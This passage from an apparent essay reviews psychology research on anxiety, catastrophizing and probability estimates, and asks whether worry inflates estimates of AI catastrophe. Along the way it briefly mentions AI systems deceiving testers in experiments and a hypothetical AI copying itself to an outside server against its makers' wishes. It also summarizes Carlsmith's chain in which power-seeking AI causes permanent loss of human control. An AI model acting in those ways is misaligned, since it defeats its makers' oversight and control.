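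A. J. Harrison, a student working on Butler and Mathews's question, repeated Bower's procedure with 12 people who were easy to hypnotize. Some became anxious by imagining a forthcoming exam. Unlike the real exam candidates in Oxford, they rated all kinds of bad events as more likely, with no greater increase for exam failure than for the rest. Butler and Mathews suggest that a real threat focuses people's thoughts more narrowly than hypnosis does.

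These results are the strongest evidence for a critic who thinks that anxious people see danger everywhere. They also count against Stöber's suggestion that frightening words work by bringing particular bad events to mind, because if that were so, a story about one kind of death shouldn't affect estimates of very different kinds. But Johnson, Tversky and Bower changed people's mood only for a short time. Their results show that a bad mood can affect estimates of many dangers at once. They don't show that people with an anxious temperament have lasting high estimates of all of them.

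Recently traumatized people may be in a similar state for longer. White and colleagues cite a study by Smith and Bryant of adults with acute stress disorder, a reaction in the first four weeks after a trauma. These patients overestimated the chance of external dangers, embarrassment and bodily symptoms. White and colleagues tentatively suggest that the sense of threat is broad at first and narrows to dangers like the original trauma as people adjust.

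In *What's the Risk?*, Hengen and Alpers (2019) looked for both general and specific effects in 630 people who answered an online survey in German. They asked people to estimate separately how likely they were to encounter something frightening and how likely the encounter was to go badly, two questions that earlier researchers had often combined. For spiders, people rated their chance of finding one in places such as a cellar or a forest, and then their chance of panicking or being bitten.

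Fear of spiders had almost no correlation with the expected chance of meeting one (0.04), and the same was true of snakes (0.07). Worriers expected to meet more everyday troubles (a correlation of 0.26), but not more spiders or snakes.

People who feared spiders did, however, expect worse outcomes from spiders, snakes and everyday troubles, which is why Hengen and Alpers describe the effect as general. It was still much stronger for spiders. Fear of spiders correlated at 0.84 with the expected chance of panicking at a spider, compared with 0.23 for panicking at a snake and 0.26 for everyday troubles ending badly. The 0.84 is less impressive than it looks, because panicking at spiders is a large part of being afraid of them, and people who expect to panic may be predicting their own reactions accurately.

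The people most afraid of spiders also had higher trait anxiety and more depressive symptoms than the least afraid, so their pessimism about snakes and everyday troubles may come from a generally anxious temperament. But the 101 people with the highest worry scores did not rate their chance of being physically harmed by a spider or snake significantly higher than the rest did.

Questionnaire data give some further support for a general tendency. Booth and colleagues analysed students' ratings of 86 bad events in Istanbul and found one statistical factor much stronger than the others. Students who gave high ratings to one kind of bad event therefore tended to give high ratings to other kinds. But that factor accounted for only 19% of the variation in the ratings. The full analysis suggested six factors, and the first three seemed to represent social misfortune, injury and illness, and incompetence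 or losing things.

In the final questionnaire, a single factor accounted for 34% to 43% of the variation in ratings of the 12 bad events, partly because Booth and colleagues kept events that fitted a single factor well. They think it is still unclear whether the bias is general or specific to certain kinds of events. The students rated every event as something that might happen to themselves, so the strong first factor is evidence only that pessimism extends from one personal misfortune to another, not that it extends to the fate of humanity.

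### Floods, pollution and weapons

*Personality Correlates of Risk Perception* (Bouyer, Bagdassarian and colleagues, 2001) reviews earlier studies of trait anxiety and disasters that threaten whole communities. Their results differ even in the direction of the effect. More anxious people expected more damage from floods in one study and from earthquakes in another, and rated a nuclear power disaster as more likely in a third. But anxiety made no difference in a study of nuclear waste, and in another study of flooding, more anxious people thought a flood was less likely.

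The effects were also small. In the study of nuclear power, the standardized weight for anxiety was 0.03, compared with 0.35 for gender. (A standardized weight is roughly like a correlation, after accounting for the other characteristics in the analysis.) Gender therefore predicted people's views of nuclear disaster far better than anxiety did.

Bouyer and colleagues then ran their own, broader study in France, partly because experts and authorities often dismiss the public's views of risk as a product of anxiety. They had 363 people, including 102 students of risk management, rate a long list of hazards from 0 ("no risk") to 10 ("extremely severe risk"). The hazards fell into ten groups, including pollutants, medical care, urban violence, weapons, and one that combined public transportation with energy production.

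Trait anxiety helped to predict the risk ratings for only one of the ten groups of hazards, psychotropic drugs such as tranquilizers and antidepressants. More anxious people rated these drugs as less risky. Bouyer and colleagues had anticipated that anxious people might play down the dangers of drugs they were taking themselves. State anxiety helped to predict the ratings for four groups. People who felt more anxious at the time gave higher ratings to pollutants, outdoor activities and common individual hazards such as hair dye and computer screens. They gave lower ratings to the group that combined public transportation and energy production, which included nuclear power plants.

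The group most relevant to the critics is weapons, which included nuclear, chemical and bacteriological weapons. Neither kind of anxiety predicted its ratings, but the average rating was already 9 out of 10, so anxious people had little room to go higher. Bouyer and colleagues also measured trait anxiety with only five questions and asked how severe a risk was, which mixes probability with harm. A better measure might have picked up a small effect. But if trait anxiety strongly influenced how people see large shared dangers, it should have predicted the ratings for at least one of pollutants, power plants and weapons.

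Anxiety may be more clearly linked to concern about a danger than to estimates of its probability. Navarro, Simpson and de-Man (1987), in *Anxiety, Locus of Control and Appraisal of Air Pollution*, studied 100 residents of Santiago, Chile. Those with higher trait anxiety were more concerned about the city's air and took more measures against pollution. That doesn't necessarily mean they thought the air was worse than others did, since people can agree about how polluted the air is but differ in how much they worry about it. Similarly, in a survey about AI, anxiety might be linked to how worried people say they are but not to the probabilities they give.

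### What kind of event is an AI catastrophe?

An AI catastrophe would kill or harm the person making the estimate, as a mugging might and a famine abroad would not. But as with a famine, an anxious person has no more reason to expect it than their calm neighbor does, because it would happen to everybody. Whether anxiety raises AI risk estimates depends on which of these features matters. The table shows what four readings of the evidence predict.

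| What anxious people overrate | AI catastrophe | Distant famine | Losing their own job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any bad event | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Any bad event that would harm them | Higher | No difference | Higher |
| Only misfortunes particular to them | No difference | No difference | Higher |
| Only what they especially fear | Higher if they fear AI | Higher if they fear famines | Higher if they fear dismissal |

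The answers White and colleagues' patients gave before treatment are evidence against the first reading, at least as a description of lasting anxiety. The fourth reading fits the research on phobias well, but it can't be a complete explanation, because trait-anxious students in Oxford gave higher ratings to a wide range of personal misfortunes.

The choice between the second and third readings matters most for AI, but famines can't help us choose because both readings predict no difference there. Floods, earthquakes and nuclear accidents are more useful because they threaten the respondent along with everyone nearby. Trait anxiety had weak and inconsistent effects on how people saw those dangers, which suggests that its effect is much smaller when a danger is shared, even if it also threatens oneself. Trait anxiety therefore most likely raises estimates of AI risk only slightly, and less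 than it raises people's estimates of risks to their own exam results or health.

Another reason to expect a small effect is that nobody has memories of an AI catastrophe. Butler and Mathews think trait-anxious people have more personal threats stored in memory and draw on them when judging what might happen. The PTSD patients' high ratings for their own type of trauma fit this idea. An AI catastrophe is also abstract enough that many people struggle to say how it would unfold. Films and news stories might supply the missing images, but they are available to calm people too.

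People's estimates of their own risk can also rise without any change in their estimates of extinction risk. If AI kills everyone during your lifetime, it kills you, so your chance of dying because of AI must be at least as high as the chance of extinction in that period. It can be much higher, because AI could also kill you in a smaller disaster that most people survive. An anxious person might put their own chance of dying because of AI at 10% and a calm person at 4%, and both could put the chance of extinction in their lifetimes at 3% without contradicting themselves.

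If fear did affect estimates of AI risk, Hengen and Alpers's distinction between encounters and outcomes suggests that it would do so by making bad outcomes seem more likely. Suppose a fearful person and a calm person both think there is an 80% chance that someone will build superintelligent AI this century. If the calm person puts the chance that it then causes a catastrophe at 5% and the fearful person puts it at 15%, their overall estimates are 4% and 12%. The whole difference comes from what they expect the AI to do once it exists. The analogy is loose because most of the outcomes in the survey were personal ones, such as panicking.

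The fourth reading makes the charge harder to test. People who are especially afraid of AI would give high estimates of AI risk, just as people who are afraid of flying give high estimates of the chance of a plane crash. But fear of AI, like anxiety in general, can result from a high estimate as well as cause one.

Asking the same people about several dangers would help show how general the effect is. If an anxious temperament raises estimates in general, anxious people should also give higher figures than calm people for nuclear war, pandemics and asteroid strikes. If they give higher figures only for AI, a general tendency to see threats is a poor explanation, and it makes more sense to examine their beliefs about AI.

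## How do anxiety and catastrophizing raise a probability judgment?

Psychologists have proposed several ways anxiety could raise someone's estimate of how likely a bad event is. More than one may operate in the same person, and some have much better evidence than others. Many of the experiments measure something close to a probability judgment, such as intrusive thoughts or quick choices between two answers, so the link to a stated probability is often inferred.

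### Memories and reasons

People often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can remember examples of it (the availability heuristic) or imagine it happening (the simulation heuristic). A homeowner who knows two people whose houses burned down will probably give a higher estimate of the risk of fire than a neighbor who knows none. If anxious people have more threats stored in memory, as Butler and Mathews think, they could give higher estimates while using the same shortcut as everyone else.

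Memory tests give this idea little support. *The Perseverative Worry Bout* (Davey and Meeten, 2016) reports that only one of nine studies found patients with generalized anxiety disorder better than other people at deliberately recalling threatening material. In one experiment, anxious patients remembered threatening words less well than people without anxiety did. Other studies tested memory without deliberate recall by having people complete words after seeing related material. Two found that patients produced more threatening words, and two did not.

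To estimate your chance of losing your job, you would probably think of reasons why it might happen, which is not much like recalling a list of words. Booth and Sharma cite a 1991 proposal by MacLeod, Williams and Bekerian that probability bias arises when reasons for bad events come to mind more easily than reasons for good ones. This explanation fits AI better than the one about memories, because a person can know many reasons to expect an AI catastrophe without having experienced one.

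*Delineating the Role of Negative Verbal Thinking in Promoting Worry* tested whether thinking about a bad outcome is enough to make it seem more likely. In the study, 80 people who worried a lot thought about either good or bad outcomes of a current worry, in words or in images. Those who thought about bad outcomes rated the feared outcome as worse than the others did (an average of 8.26 compared with 7.00), but they did not rate it as significantly more likely (6.35 compared with 6.05), and it made no difference whether they used words or images.

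With groups of this size, the true difference in probability ratings could plausibly be from −0.7 to 1.3 points, so a moderate effect is still possible. The participants had also presumably imagined the bad outcome many times before the study. Someone picturing human extinction for the first time might react more strongly.

### Reading a feeling as evidence

A person who feels uneasy about a trip may conclude that the trip is dangerous. They are treating the feeling as evidence, which can mislead them if something else caused it, such as too much coffee. Researchers can test whether people use anxiety as evidence by checking whether their risk estimates fall once they believe that something irrelevant caused it.

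Gasper and Clore (1998) ran this test in *The persistent use of negative affect by anxious individuals to estimate risk*. In their first experiment, people low in trait anxiety gave lower risk estimates when they attributed their current anxiety to something unrelated to the judgment, but people high in trait anxiety did not. A second experiment suggested that this correction works only when the feeling differs from a person's usual mood. Someone who is usually calm will accept that coffee caused their anxiety, while someone who is often anxious finds the feeling normal and takes it as a response to the world.

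The people who were anxious most of the time were the ones who did not discount the feeling, although they had more reason to. Frequent anxiety is weaker evidence of danger, just as a smoke alarm that goes off every day is weaker evidence of fire than one that goes off once a year.

The result may also help explain why Stravinsky's music made Stöber's students more anxious without changing their judgments. They knew they had just listened to unsettling music, so many of them may have blamed it for how they felt. (This can't be the whole story if the more anxious students were unable to make that correction.)

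A critic who tells worried people that they are "just anxious" gives them another explanation for their feelings, much as Gasper and Clore did. If AI risk estimates change as the estimates in those experiments did, the remark would most affect usually calm people who have had a fright and least affect people with an anxious temperament, the people the critic has in mind. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI.

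### Ambiguous signs and bad news

Anxious people tend to interpret ambiguous situations negatively. *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety* (Yamamori and Robinson, 2023) describes a task that gives some idea of how they decide in such situations. Participants learned to press one key for a small circle and another for a large one, and correct answers earned a higher reward for one size than for the other. They then saw a circle halfway between the two sizes. Healthy participants mostly pressed the key for the higher reward, while anxious and depressed participants pressed it less often, as if they expected the worse of the two results.

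The researchers analyzed the choices and response times with a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as evidence that builds up until it reaches the threshold for one of two answers. A person can favor the gloomy answer because they start closer to its threshold, or because the evidence builds toward it faster. The two groups differed in the speed of this buildup, called the drift rate. Anxious and depressed people therefore seemed to gather more negative evidence from the same circle while looking at it.

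Yamamori and Robinson also cite a different analysis of the task, which fits the idea that these participants already believed bad outcomes were more common. A strong enough expectation can change what an ambiguous sign seems to mean, so the result doesn't show that the participants misperceived what they saw.

Training experiments show that interpretation can affect worry. Davey and Meeten describe one in which people who worried a lot practiced with ambiguous stories. Half of them met only harmless interpretations, while the others met harmless and threatening ones equally often. Researchers then counted the negative thoughts that intruded while everyone tried to concentrate on their breathing, and the first group had fewer. The same researchers later got a similar result by training worriers to attend to harmless information, although this training did not make them feel less anxious.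 In both experiments, the thoughts that did intrude were about as negative as before. Fewer intrusive thoughts may lead to lower probability estimates, but neither experiment measured such estimates.

Anxious and depressed people also seem to learn more from bad results. Yamamori and Robinson describe a meta-analysis of 27 studies with more than 3,000 participants, in which these people learned faster from punishments and more slowly from rewards than healthy people did. A simplified calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a person updates the estimated chance p of a bad result each time they see an outcome:

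- after a bad result, p rises by a × (1 − p);
- after a good result, p falls by b × p.

If bad results occur a fraction q of the time, p settles on average at qa / (qa + (1 − q)b). When a and b are equal, this is just q, so the person is right in the long run. If a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, bad results count three times as much as good ones, and a person who sees bad results 10% of the time will settle on an estimate of around 25%.

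The real differences in learning are more complicated and may depend on the kind of anxiety. In another study that Yamamori and Robinson describe, people whose anxiety took the form of worry learned more from threat, but people with bodily symptoms such as muscle tension learned more from safety.

Nobody can learn the rate of AI catastrophes by trial and error, but anyone who follows the field sees many ambiguous results. When an AI system deceives its testers in an experiment, one reader may think the artificial setup produced the behavior, while another may see an early form of something dangerous. If the second reader always chooses the gloomier interpretation and forgets reassuring results sooner, a small difference in temperament could add up over several years of reading. I expect this process to affect estimates of AI risk more than memories of past threats do.

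### Threats that seem to grow

Some people tend to imagine threats as rapidly approaching or getting worse. Psychologists call this a looming cognitive style. A person with this style who hears an odd noise in the car engine imagines it getting louder until the car breaks down on the highway. Someone without it might imagine the noise staying the same.

Yeo, Hong and Riskind (2020), in *Looming Cognitive Style and Its Associations with Anxiety and Depression*, combined 141 results from 61 articles and found that looming cognitive style had moderate correlations with anxiety and depression, generally stronger for anxiety. Most of the studies came from Riskind, the theory's leading proponent, and they usually relied on a questionnaire that asks people to imagine threatening situations and describe how these would develop.

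Yeo and colleagues also cite experiments in which a danger that started out unlikely but quickly became more likely upset people more than one that was likely from the start. How upset people feel therefore depends partly on the direction of change. This can raise an estimate if a person extends the change too far, for instance by assuming that a risk that has risen from 1% to 3% will soon reach 30%. However, the looming style predicted anxiety even when researchers controlled for a tendency to overestimate the probability of threats, so the two can't be the same thing.

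This theory is hard to apply to AI because AI systems really are improving quickly. A person who pictures them as much more capable in three years is making an ordinary forecast. The looming style would cause error only if the person imagined the danger growing faster than the evidence supports, or ignored things that might improve at the same time, such as safety techniques.

### Weak attentional control

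Attentional control is the ability to focus on what you choose and ignore distractions. Booth and Sharma measured it in their 857 Kent students with a questionnaire about things like getting distracted while working hard. Students with weaker control had a more pessimistic probability bias (average correlation −0.38 across the four studies). The link weakened but remained when the researchers controlled for trait anxiety and depression.

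Students in the top third for attentional control rated good events as clearly more likely than bad ones, while those in the bottom third rated them as about equally likely. Booth and Sharma suggest that people's usual optimism about their own future may take some mental effort, and that easily distracted people are less able to keep it up. Students with better control may, for example, be better at searching their memories for reasons to expect good events.

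Two of the studies tested whether the link arises because people with good attentional control manage their emotions better, but this explained only part of it. Anxious students with weak control were no more pessimistic than you would expect from adding the two effects together, so weak control does not seem to make anxiety distort judgment more.

All of this evidence comes from students' reports of their own attention, and gloomy students may underrate their abilities. Controlling for anxiety and depression reduces that problem, but experiments that put a load on people's attention would be better evidence. The relevance to AI is also doubtful, since attentional control did not predict students' estimates of how likely the same events were to happen to a classmate.

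### Which comes first?

If anxiety raises estimates, making people anxious should raise them and calming people should lower them. Constans and Mathews (1993), in *Mood and the Subjective Risk of Future Events*, found that changing people's moods through imagination shifted their ratings of future risks. Johnson and Tversky's newspaper stories had a similar effect. But these methods may work through the thoughts they prompt rather than through mood, as Stöber suspected, and the music he used had no effect.

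People in therapy often give lower probability estimates as their anxiety declines. Foa and colleagues found this for social phobia, and White and colleagues found it for PTSD. Booth and Sharma cite a 2019 study that found long-lasting improvement after brief therapy for social anxiety. These results are weak evidence about whether lower anxiety causes lower estimates or the reverse, because cognitive behavioral therapy teaches people to question their predictions. Some patients probably become calmer because a feared event now seems unlikely.

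Many clinical theories assume instead that probability estimates affect anxiety. Booth and Sharma cite Foa and Kozak's suggestion that probability bias helps maintain anxiety disorders. Longitudinal studies give some support to a related idea, that the way people think about threats can precede a rise in symptoms. In several studies cited by Yeo and colleagues, people who imagined threats as looming went on to show increases in social anxiety, worry and obsessive-compulsive symptoms. However, some third factor, such as a stressful year, could produce both the thinking and the symptoms.

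Anxiety can also raise an estimate of AI risk while the estimate raises anxiety. Suppose Maria reads a report on AI and raises her estimate from 2% to 10%. The higher estimate makes her anxious. She sleeps badly, reads more about AI, and interprets the next ambiguous result as a bad sign, which raises her estimate to 13%. The report caused the first eight percentage points of the increase, and anxiety caused the last three. If a psychologist measured her anxiety and her estimate only at the end, all eleven points might look like an effect of anxiety.

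Reverse causation, in which a high estimate of the risk makes a person more anxious, is especially plausible for AI because most people had no estimate until recently. Many first took the idea of an AI catastrophe seriously as adults and can remember when they did, whereas a fear of spiders may go back to childhood. To separate the two directions, a researcher could measure people's trait anxiety before they learn about the arguments for AI risk and then see how much each person's estimate changes afterward.

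### The "what if" interview

*Catastrophizing and Risk-Taking* defines catastrophizing as overestimating the probability of a catastrophe, which assumes an error, as the everyday use of the word does. The definition also doesn't describe what a catastrophizer's thoughts are like. Researchers have mostly used an interview to study those thoughts.

Vasey and Borkovec (1992), in *A catastrophizing assessment of worrisome thoughts*, developed the catastrophizing interview by reversing a therapy technique called decatastrophizing. In that technique, a therapist helps a client examine a feared outcome until it seems less likely or more bearable. In the interview, the researcher asks what worries the person about a topic, then what would be bad about each answer, until the person has nothing to add. A student might start with exams and go on to bad grades, disappointed parents and a lonely old age.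 Participants report how uncomfortable they feel along the way and rate how likely the events are.

Vasey and Borkovec compared chronic worriers with people who did not worry much, using two topics. The worriers produced chains of events with significantly more steps. Their discomfort rose as they went on, while the other group's did not change. The worriers also rated the events in their chains as more likely to happen.

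But the two groups imagined mostly the same kinds of events. Calm people can evidently follow a worry to a terrible conclusion when asked, but they stop sooner, don't get upset and think the conclusion less likely. Vasey and Borkovec suggest that chronic worriers have asked themselves "what if?" so often that they have many answers ready. This is another version of the availability explanation, but the poor results of the memory tests might not count against it, because those tests used lists of words rather than people's rehearsed answers to their own questions.

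Worriers may also find it harder to stop. Davey and Meeten argue that worriers set themselves strict goals for dealing with a threat, then use their mood to judge whether they have met them. Because worrying makes them feel bad, they may conclude that they have not yet dealt with the problem and keep worrying. Worriers tend to keep going for longer even when the chain is about something positive, which suggests that the number of steps partly measures persistence.

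*The development and psychometric properties of a self-report Catastrophizing Questionnaire* identifies other weaknesses in the interview: the interviewer knows who has a diagnosis, there is no objective way to score how catastrophic a step is, and the procedure may push people to invent steps they would never have thought of alone. An interviewer who expects a worrier to have more to say could wait longer for the next answer.

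The difference between the groups does not show whether worriers lowered their ratings as their chains grew longer. They should have in some chains. If the student could end up lonely only through bad grades and disappointed parents, loneliness can't be more likely than bad grades. But people end up lonely for many reasons, so rating loneliness as more likely than failing an exam would not be a mistake. To find an error, a researcher would need to ask how likely the whole sequence is and compare the answer with the ratings of the separate steps.

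### Five steps at 80%

Suppose the employee whose boss asks for a meeting imagines the five steps below. Each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. (These are very gloomy numbers for a meeting, but they keep the arithmetic simple.)

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The boss fires me | 80% | 80% |
| I can't find another job | 80% | 64% |
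| I lose the house | 80% | 51% |
| My marriage breaks down | 80% | 41% |
| I grow old in poverty | 80% | 33% |

Each step is 80% likely, but the probability of the whole sequence is only 33%. It may feel higher because, by the time the employee thinks about the marriage, they are already picturing a life without a job or a house, so 80% seems to be the relevant number. Someone who judges the ending by the probability of the last step, or by the average probability of the steps, will put it at 80%.

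The 33% is the probability of reaching poverty in old age through this particular chain of events. Poverty could also follow from illness or a bad investment, and a second, independent route with a 33% chance would raise the total probability to 55%. A person can therefore give a high estimate for the ending without misjudging the chain.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a chain still gives a bad estimate if those probabilities are badly wrong. Purdue University gives the example of a classroom poster warning children that if they lose their pen, they will die. A lost pen leads to no notes, no studying, failure at school, no job, no money, no food and then death. Even if each of these seven steps had an 80% chance of following from the last, a lost pen would have a 21% chance of leading to death, which is absurdly high. The poster leaves out all the ways to avoid these outcomes.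 The child could borrow a pen, copy a friend's notes, or do badly at school and still find work.

### Catastrophizing and arguments for AI catastrophe

Many arguments for AI catastrophe are also chains that start with something fairly ordinary and end with everyone dead. A company builds a system that plans better than people do, the system has goals its makers did not intend, it gains power to pursue them, and people can't stop it. A critic who knows the clinical literature might reasonably see a resemblance to catastrophizing.

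The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is a useful comparison because it gives a probability for each step on the condition that the earlier steps have happened, as the employee does.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a reasonable cost, AI that plans strategically and outperforms them at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
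| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still seem attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% | 5% |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

Carlsmith's chain is longer than the employee's and ends in something much worse, but the probability he reaches is only about 5%. A chain is therefore not catastrophizing just because it is long or ends badly. Writing down the steps also lets other people say where they disagree. Reviewers who gave their own probabilities for Carlsmith's steps reached overall estimates from far below 1% to above 75%.

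A good argument also considers alternatives, which the poster fails to do. For AI, this means asking at each step what might prevent the next one. Companies might notice dangerous behavior in a weaker system and fix it, or governments might step in after a smaller disaster. Therapists ask for something similar. Clients using Psychology Tools' *Decatastrophizing CBT Worksheet* consider how likely a feared event is, how severe it would be and what would help them cope. A person who has honestly worked through these questions about AI and still says 20% has done much of what a therapist would ask.

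Openness to revision is harder to judge. *Approaching Cognitive Behavior Therapy For Generalized Anxiety Disorder* describes a form on which clients write down a feared outcome in enough detail for a film director to set up the scene. After the event, they record whether the outcome was better or worse than they expected. Someone who worries every day about being late for work can discover this way that they are almost always on time.

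People who worry about AI can't do this for extinction, but they can do it for predictions about earlier events. Someone might predict that by a certain date an AI system will copy itself to an outside server against its makers' wishes. If several such predictions fail and the person's estimate doesn't change, the estimate looks more like a worry than a forecast. Valentine's suggestion that people look again in January 2028 is a similar test, but a weak one for most estimates, because a person who correctly expects a 2% chance of catastrophe each year will still usually see several years without one.

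In 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. The direction of a change doesn't show whether it was a good response to evidence, so a critic couldn't settle that question by pointing out that a catastrophizer's estimates also go up.

Someone can worry about a subject and still think about it well. Davey, Hampton and colleagues (1992), in *Some Characteristics of Worrying*, separated worry from trait anxiety in 105 students in London. Among students with similar trait anxiety, those who worried more were somewhat more likely to look for information about a stressful problem (a correlation of 0.23) and to act on it (0.29), but also to avoid the problem (0.30) or vent their feelings about it. Among students who worried equally, those with more trait anxiety had less confidence in their ability to solve problems and used less logical analysis. People who worry about AI and respond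 by reading papers may therefore resemble the worriers more than the anxious students. Davey and colleagues warn, however, that someone who is high in both can keep searching for information without ever trusting a solution.

### Can a careful argument still mislead?

Anxiety can affect an estimate even when every step has a stated probability. Someone slightly gloomy about each ambiguous question could add ten percentage points to each of Carlsmith's first five steps. No single change would look unreasonable, but the final estimate would rise from 5% to 12%. Someone slightly more cheerful could subtract ten points from each and get less than 2%. A long argument can therefore magnify small differences in temperament, while the person making it may feel that the arithmetic has prevented this.

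Detailed scenarios can also inflate the estimates of people who aren't anxious. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in the coming year. They asked another group to estimate the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break in relations. The second scenario can't be more likely than the first, since it is one of the ways the first could happen. Yet the forecasters who read it gave estimates about three times as high on average. The invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations and made it easier to imagine.

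A detailed story about how AI kills everyone could have the same effect. It might describe which company builds the system, how the system escapes and what it does next, and each detail would make the story more convincing but less likely to be exactly true. Anyone therefore has good reason to distrust an estimate they formed just after reading such a story. The effect also occurs in calm readers, so it is not evidence that people with high estimates have an anxious temperament.

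Breaking an argument into steps can lead to the opposite error, an estimate that is too low. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. You can make almost any event look very unlikely by dividing it into enough stages and giving each a moderate probability. Ten stages at 70% each give less than 3%. People who do this often forget that the sixth stage may be nearly certain once the first five have happened, and they leave out other ways the event could happen. Some people who think Carlsmith's total is too low object to his method for this reason.

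Hopeful forecasts often depend on a chain of events too. For example, one might assume that researchers will find a reliable way to control very capable AI, that they will find it in time, that every leading company will use it, and that nobody will steal a system and remove the controls. If each of these four steps has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the whole story has a 41% chance. Someone who finds the story easy to imagine may overestimate its probability because they don't multiply the steps, though clinicians wouldn't call this error catastrophizing.

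## Are anxious people's estimates less accurate than calm people's?

Studies that compare predictions with outcomes mostly find that people with severe anxiety or depression are less accurate than others. On average, though, the difference for depression is tiny, and the errors aren't always pessimistic. Most of these studies measured depression instead of anxiety and asked people about their own lives.

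### What a gap between two groups can mean

Suppose the anxious people in a town put their chance of catching flu this winter at 30% on average, and the calm people put theirs at 10%. The table shows four possible outcomes.

| Who catches flu | Anxious people's 30% | Calm people's 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 12% of both groups | 18 points too high | 2 points too low |
| 28% of both groups | 2 points too high | 18 points too low |
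| 28% of the anxious, 12% of the calm | 2 points too high | 2 points too low |
| 12% of the anxious, 28% of the calm | 18 points too high | 18 points too low |

The gap between the groups is the same in every row, so we need the outcomes to tell which group is less accurate. If both groups catch flu at the same rate, the calm people's average estimate is closer to that rate when it is below 20%, and the anxious people's is closer when it is above 20%.

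Anxious and calm people may also catch flu at different rates. A chronic illness can make someone both anxious and prone to infection, in which case the anxious group is right to give a higher estimate. Or anxious people may get vaccinated and avoid crowded trains while calm people don't, so that calm people catch flu more often despite giving lower estimates.

A group can also be right on average and still predict badly. Suppose 20% of a town catches flu. In one group, everyone puts their own risk at 20%. In another, half the people say 0% and half say 40%, with no connection to who falls ill. Neither group is too pessimistic or too optimistic on average, but the second group's estimates are much less useful. Psychologists call this scatter imprecision and distinguish it from bias, which is error in one direction.

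### How often worries come true

In *Exposing Worry's Deceit* (2020), LaFreniere and Newman checked whether the worries of 29 people with generalized anxiety disorder came true. For 10 days, participants wrote down their worries whenever prompted and reviewed the day's entries each night. They tracked the outcomes for 30 days, and independent raters coded the records. Overall, 91.4% of the worries did not come true, and the most common result for an individual was that none did.

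A worry that doesn't come true is not necessarily a wrong estimate, because people can worry about things they consider unlikely. Suppose ten people each lie awake over a lump that a doctor has told them is harmless nine times out of ten. If they believe the doctor and one of the lumps turns out to be cancer, nine of the ten worries didn't come true, but nobody misjudged the odds.

LaFreniere and Newman also asked participants for probabilities, which were on average much higher than the rate at which the worries came true. This is better evidence of error. However, participants gave two probabilities for each worry, one emotional and one logical, according to Sloat's *Researchers Prove That What You're Worried About Isn't Likely to Come True*. LaFreniere told Sloat that some people felt a worry was 85% likely to come true but rationally put the chance at zero. Since 8.6% of the worries came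 true, someone who always answered zero would probably have been slightly too optimistic.

It matters which of these two numbers people give when asked for their p(doom). A person might feel at night that catastrophe is more likely than not, and still write 10% on a survey the next day after thinking about the arguments. Evidence that gut feelings are inaccurate doesn't show that the 10% estimate is wrong.

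The worry study also had no calm comparison group, so we don't know how often calm people's worries come true. And it covered only events that the participants worried about. Everyone overestimates some dangers and underestimates others, and people probably worry most about the ones they overestimate. A diary of worries would therefore make a person look pessimistic even if their errors cancel out overall.

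Some worries also fail to come true because the person did something about them. Sloat mentions that women who worry moderately are more likely to get screened for cancer than women who worry very little or a great deal. If someone records a worry about missing a deadline, then works all weekend and meets it, the worry counts as untrue even though it may have been reasonable at the time.

### Predictions about ordinary events

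Giving everyone the same list of events avoids the problem of self-chosen worries. Strunk, Lopez and DeRubeis (2006), in *Depressive symptoms are associated with unrealistic negative predictions of future life events*, recruited 153 people online whose depressive symptoms ranged widely. The participants estimated the probability that each of 40 events would happen to them in the next 30 days, and later reported which ones had.

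People with many depressive symptoms were too pessimistic. Those with mild symptoms showed no bias, and those with few symptoms were slightly too optimistic, though not significantly so. People with more symptoms also predicted undesirable events less precisely. An Ohio State University study, *Moderators of the Relationship between Cognitive Bias and Depressive Symptoms* (2007), found the same relationship between symptoms and bias.

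People with mild symptoms showed the least bias, with little tilt toward optimism or pessimism in their predictions. This doesn't fit the idea that gloomy people are always worse judges. A critic would need to know how depressed a person who worries about AI is, because the study supports a correction for severe depression but not for mild symptoms.

Strunk also co-wrote a newer and larger study, which Dolan (2026) describes in *Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias*. The researchers followed 372 adults, who had either very many or very few depressive symptoms, for several months. Three times, a month apart, the participants estimated the percentage chance of each of 40 common events. Half of the events were good, such as a leisure trip, and half were bad, such as a headache. The participants also reported which of the events had happened in the previous month.

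The depressed participants underestimated how often good things would happen to them, and the others overestimated it. For bad events, people with more depressive symptoms made less accurate predictions, but Dolan describes this as inaccuracy in either direction, whether too gloomy or too hopeful. If this pattern carries over to estimates of AI risk, which are also about a bad event, a depressed person's estimate deserves less trust, but we have no particular reason to think it is too high.

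The depressed participants also had fewer good things happen to them, so some of the difference in expectations was accurate. The researchers could still call them pessimistic because their predictions were low even compared with their own outcomes.

After a good event, the depressed participants raised their expectations for the following month more readily than the others did, but they often lowered them again a month later. Changes to their predictions about bad events tended to last. This might matter for someone who reads about AI for years, if alarming news changes their estimate permanently and reassuring news does so only for a month. But the participants were learning about headaches and quarrels, which they experienced themselves.

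Participants in both studies reported their own outcomes. Someone who feels low may forget a pleasant evening or count a minor disagreement as a fight, which would make gloomy predictions look more accurate than they were. Neither study's main results concern anxiety, so applying them to anxious people depends on the large overlap between anxiety and depression.

### Are depressed people more realistic?

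The theory of depressive realism holds that depressed people see the world more accurately than others do. Lauren Alloy and Lyn Yvonne Abramson proposed it after an experiment they published in 1979. College students decided whether to press a button, watched whether a green light came on, and judged how much control they had over it. Depressed students were better at recognizing when they had no control, while the others tended to think they had some. Other researchers have cited the study more than 2,000 times, according to UC Berkeley Haas' *Depressive Realism* (2022).

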